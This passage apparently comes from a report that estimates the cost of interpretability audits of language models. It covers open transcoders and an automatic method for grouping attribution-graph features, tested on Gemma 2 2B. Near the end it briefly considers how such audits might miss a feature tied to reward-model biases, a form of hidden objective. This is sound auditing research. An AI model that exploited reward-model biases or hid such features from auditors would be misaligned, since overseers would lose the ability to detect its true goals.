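An auditor who studies an open model may not have to train a transcoder. Hanna and colleagues list separate-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The Gemma transcoders come from Gemma Scope, an earlier Google DeepMind release. There are also CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One of the Gemma CLTs has 2.5 million features, so by the formula, using it instead of training an equivalent one saves about 260 H100-hours per billion training tokens.

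Open transcoders save the most money on small models, where training was affordable anyway. For a closed production model, only the developer or an outside auditor with the developer's permission can get the access needed to train a transcoder. Open transcoders are most useful when a company has fine-tuned an open model for its own product, but they describe the model before fine-tuning, so the auditor has the same problem as with a new checkpoint.

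### Grouping features automatically

To reduce reading time, researchers have tried to automate the grouping of features into supernodes. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) first have a language model pick out the main concepts in a prompt and write four or five short test prompts about them. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Their program then records where each feature in the graph is most active across the test prompts.

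The program labels a feature "Texas" if the feature always peaks on that word, and "Say (capital)" if it peaks on words such as "is" and "the" just before "capital". It uses fixed rules to sort features into four types and merges those with the same type and name. Anyone who disagrees with a label can see which rule produced it and change it.

For the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B, the program placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes. The published human version has 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic version accounts for more of the influence (a completeness score of 0.83 versus 0.70, and a replacement score of 0.53 versus 0.30), partly because it includes about 20 times as many features.

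Birardi and Paulo also tested the groups by intervention. They took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state's own city, state and capital, and activated those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. With the automatic groups for Texas, the model switched to Austin in 40 of 49 cases, compared with 38 for the human groups and none for random features. The automatic method chose the features to suppress in both the automatic and human tests, so the experiment compares the two methods only on the Texas features.

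In larger tests, the automatic groups redirected the answer in 73 percent of swaps between state capitals and 78 percent of swaps between book authors, but only 42 percent between company founders and 19 percent between painters' first names. The researchers tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each swap, and counted the swap as a success if any of them worked.

If such a program cut the reading time per graph from 90 minutes to 30, the 1,000 graphs would take 500 hours instead of 1,500. But its labels might come only from concepts visible in the prompt or the answer. If the request were for a one-line poem, the test prompts would probably be about poems, roses and violets. The request doesn't mention reward models, so the program probably wouldn't test for them. It might label the main RM-bias feature after the word that activated the feature most, or leave the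 feature out of every group.

An auditor could instead use the program to filter out the obvious features and then read the rest by hand. In the Dallas graph, 724 features belonged to no group. Most of them are probably unimportant, so the auditor could start with the few that most influence the answer.
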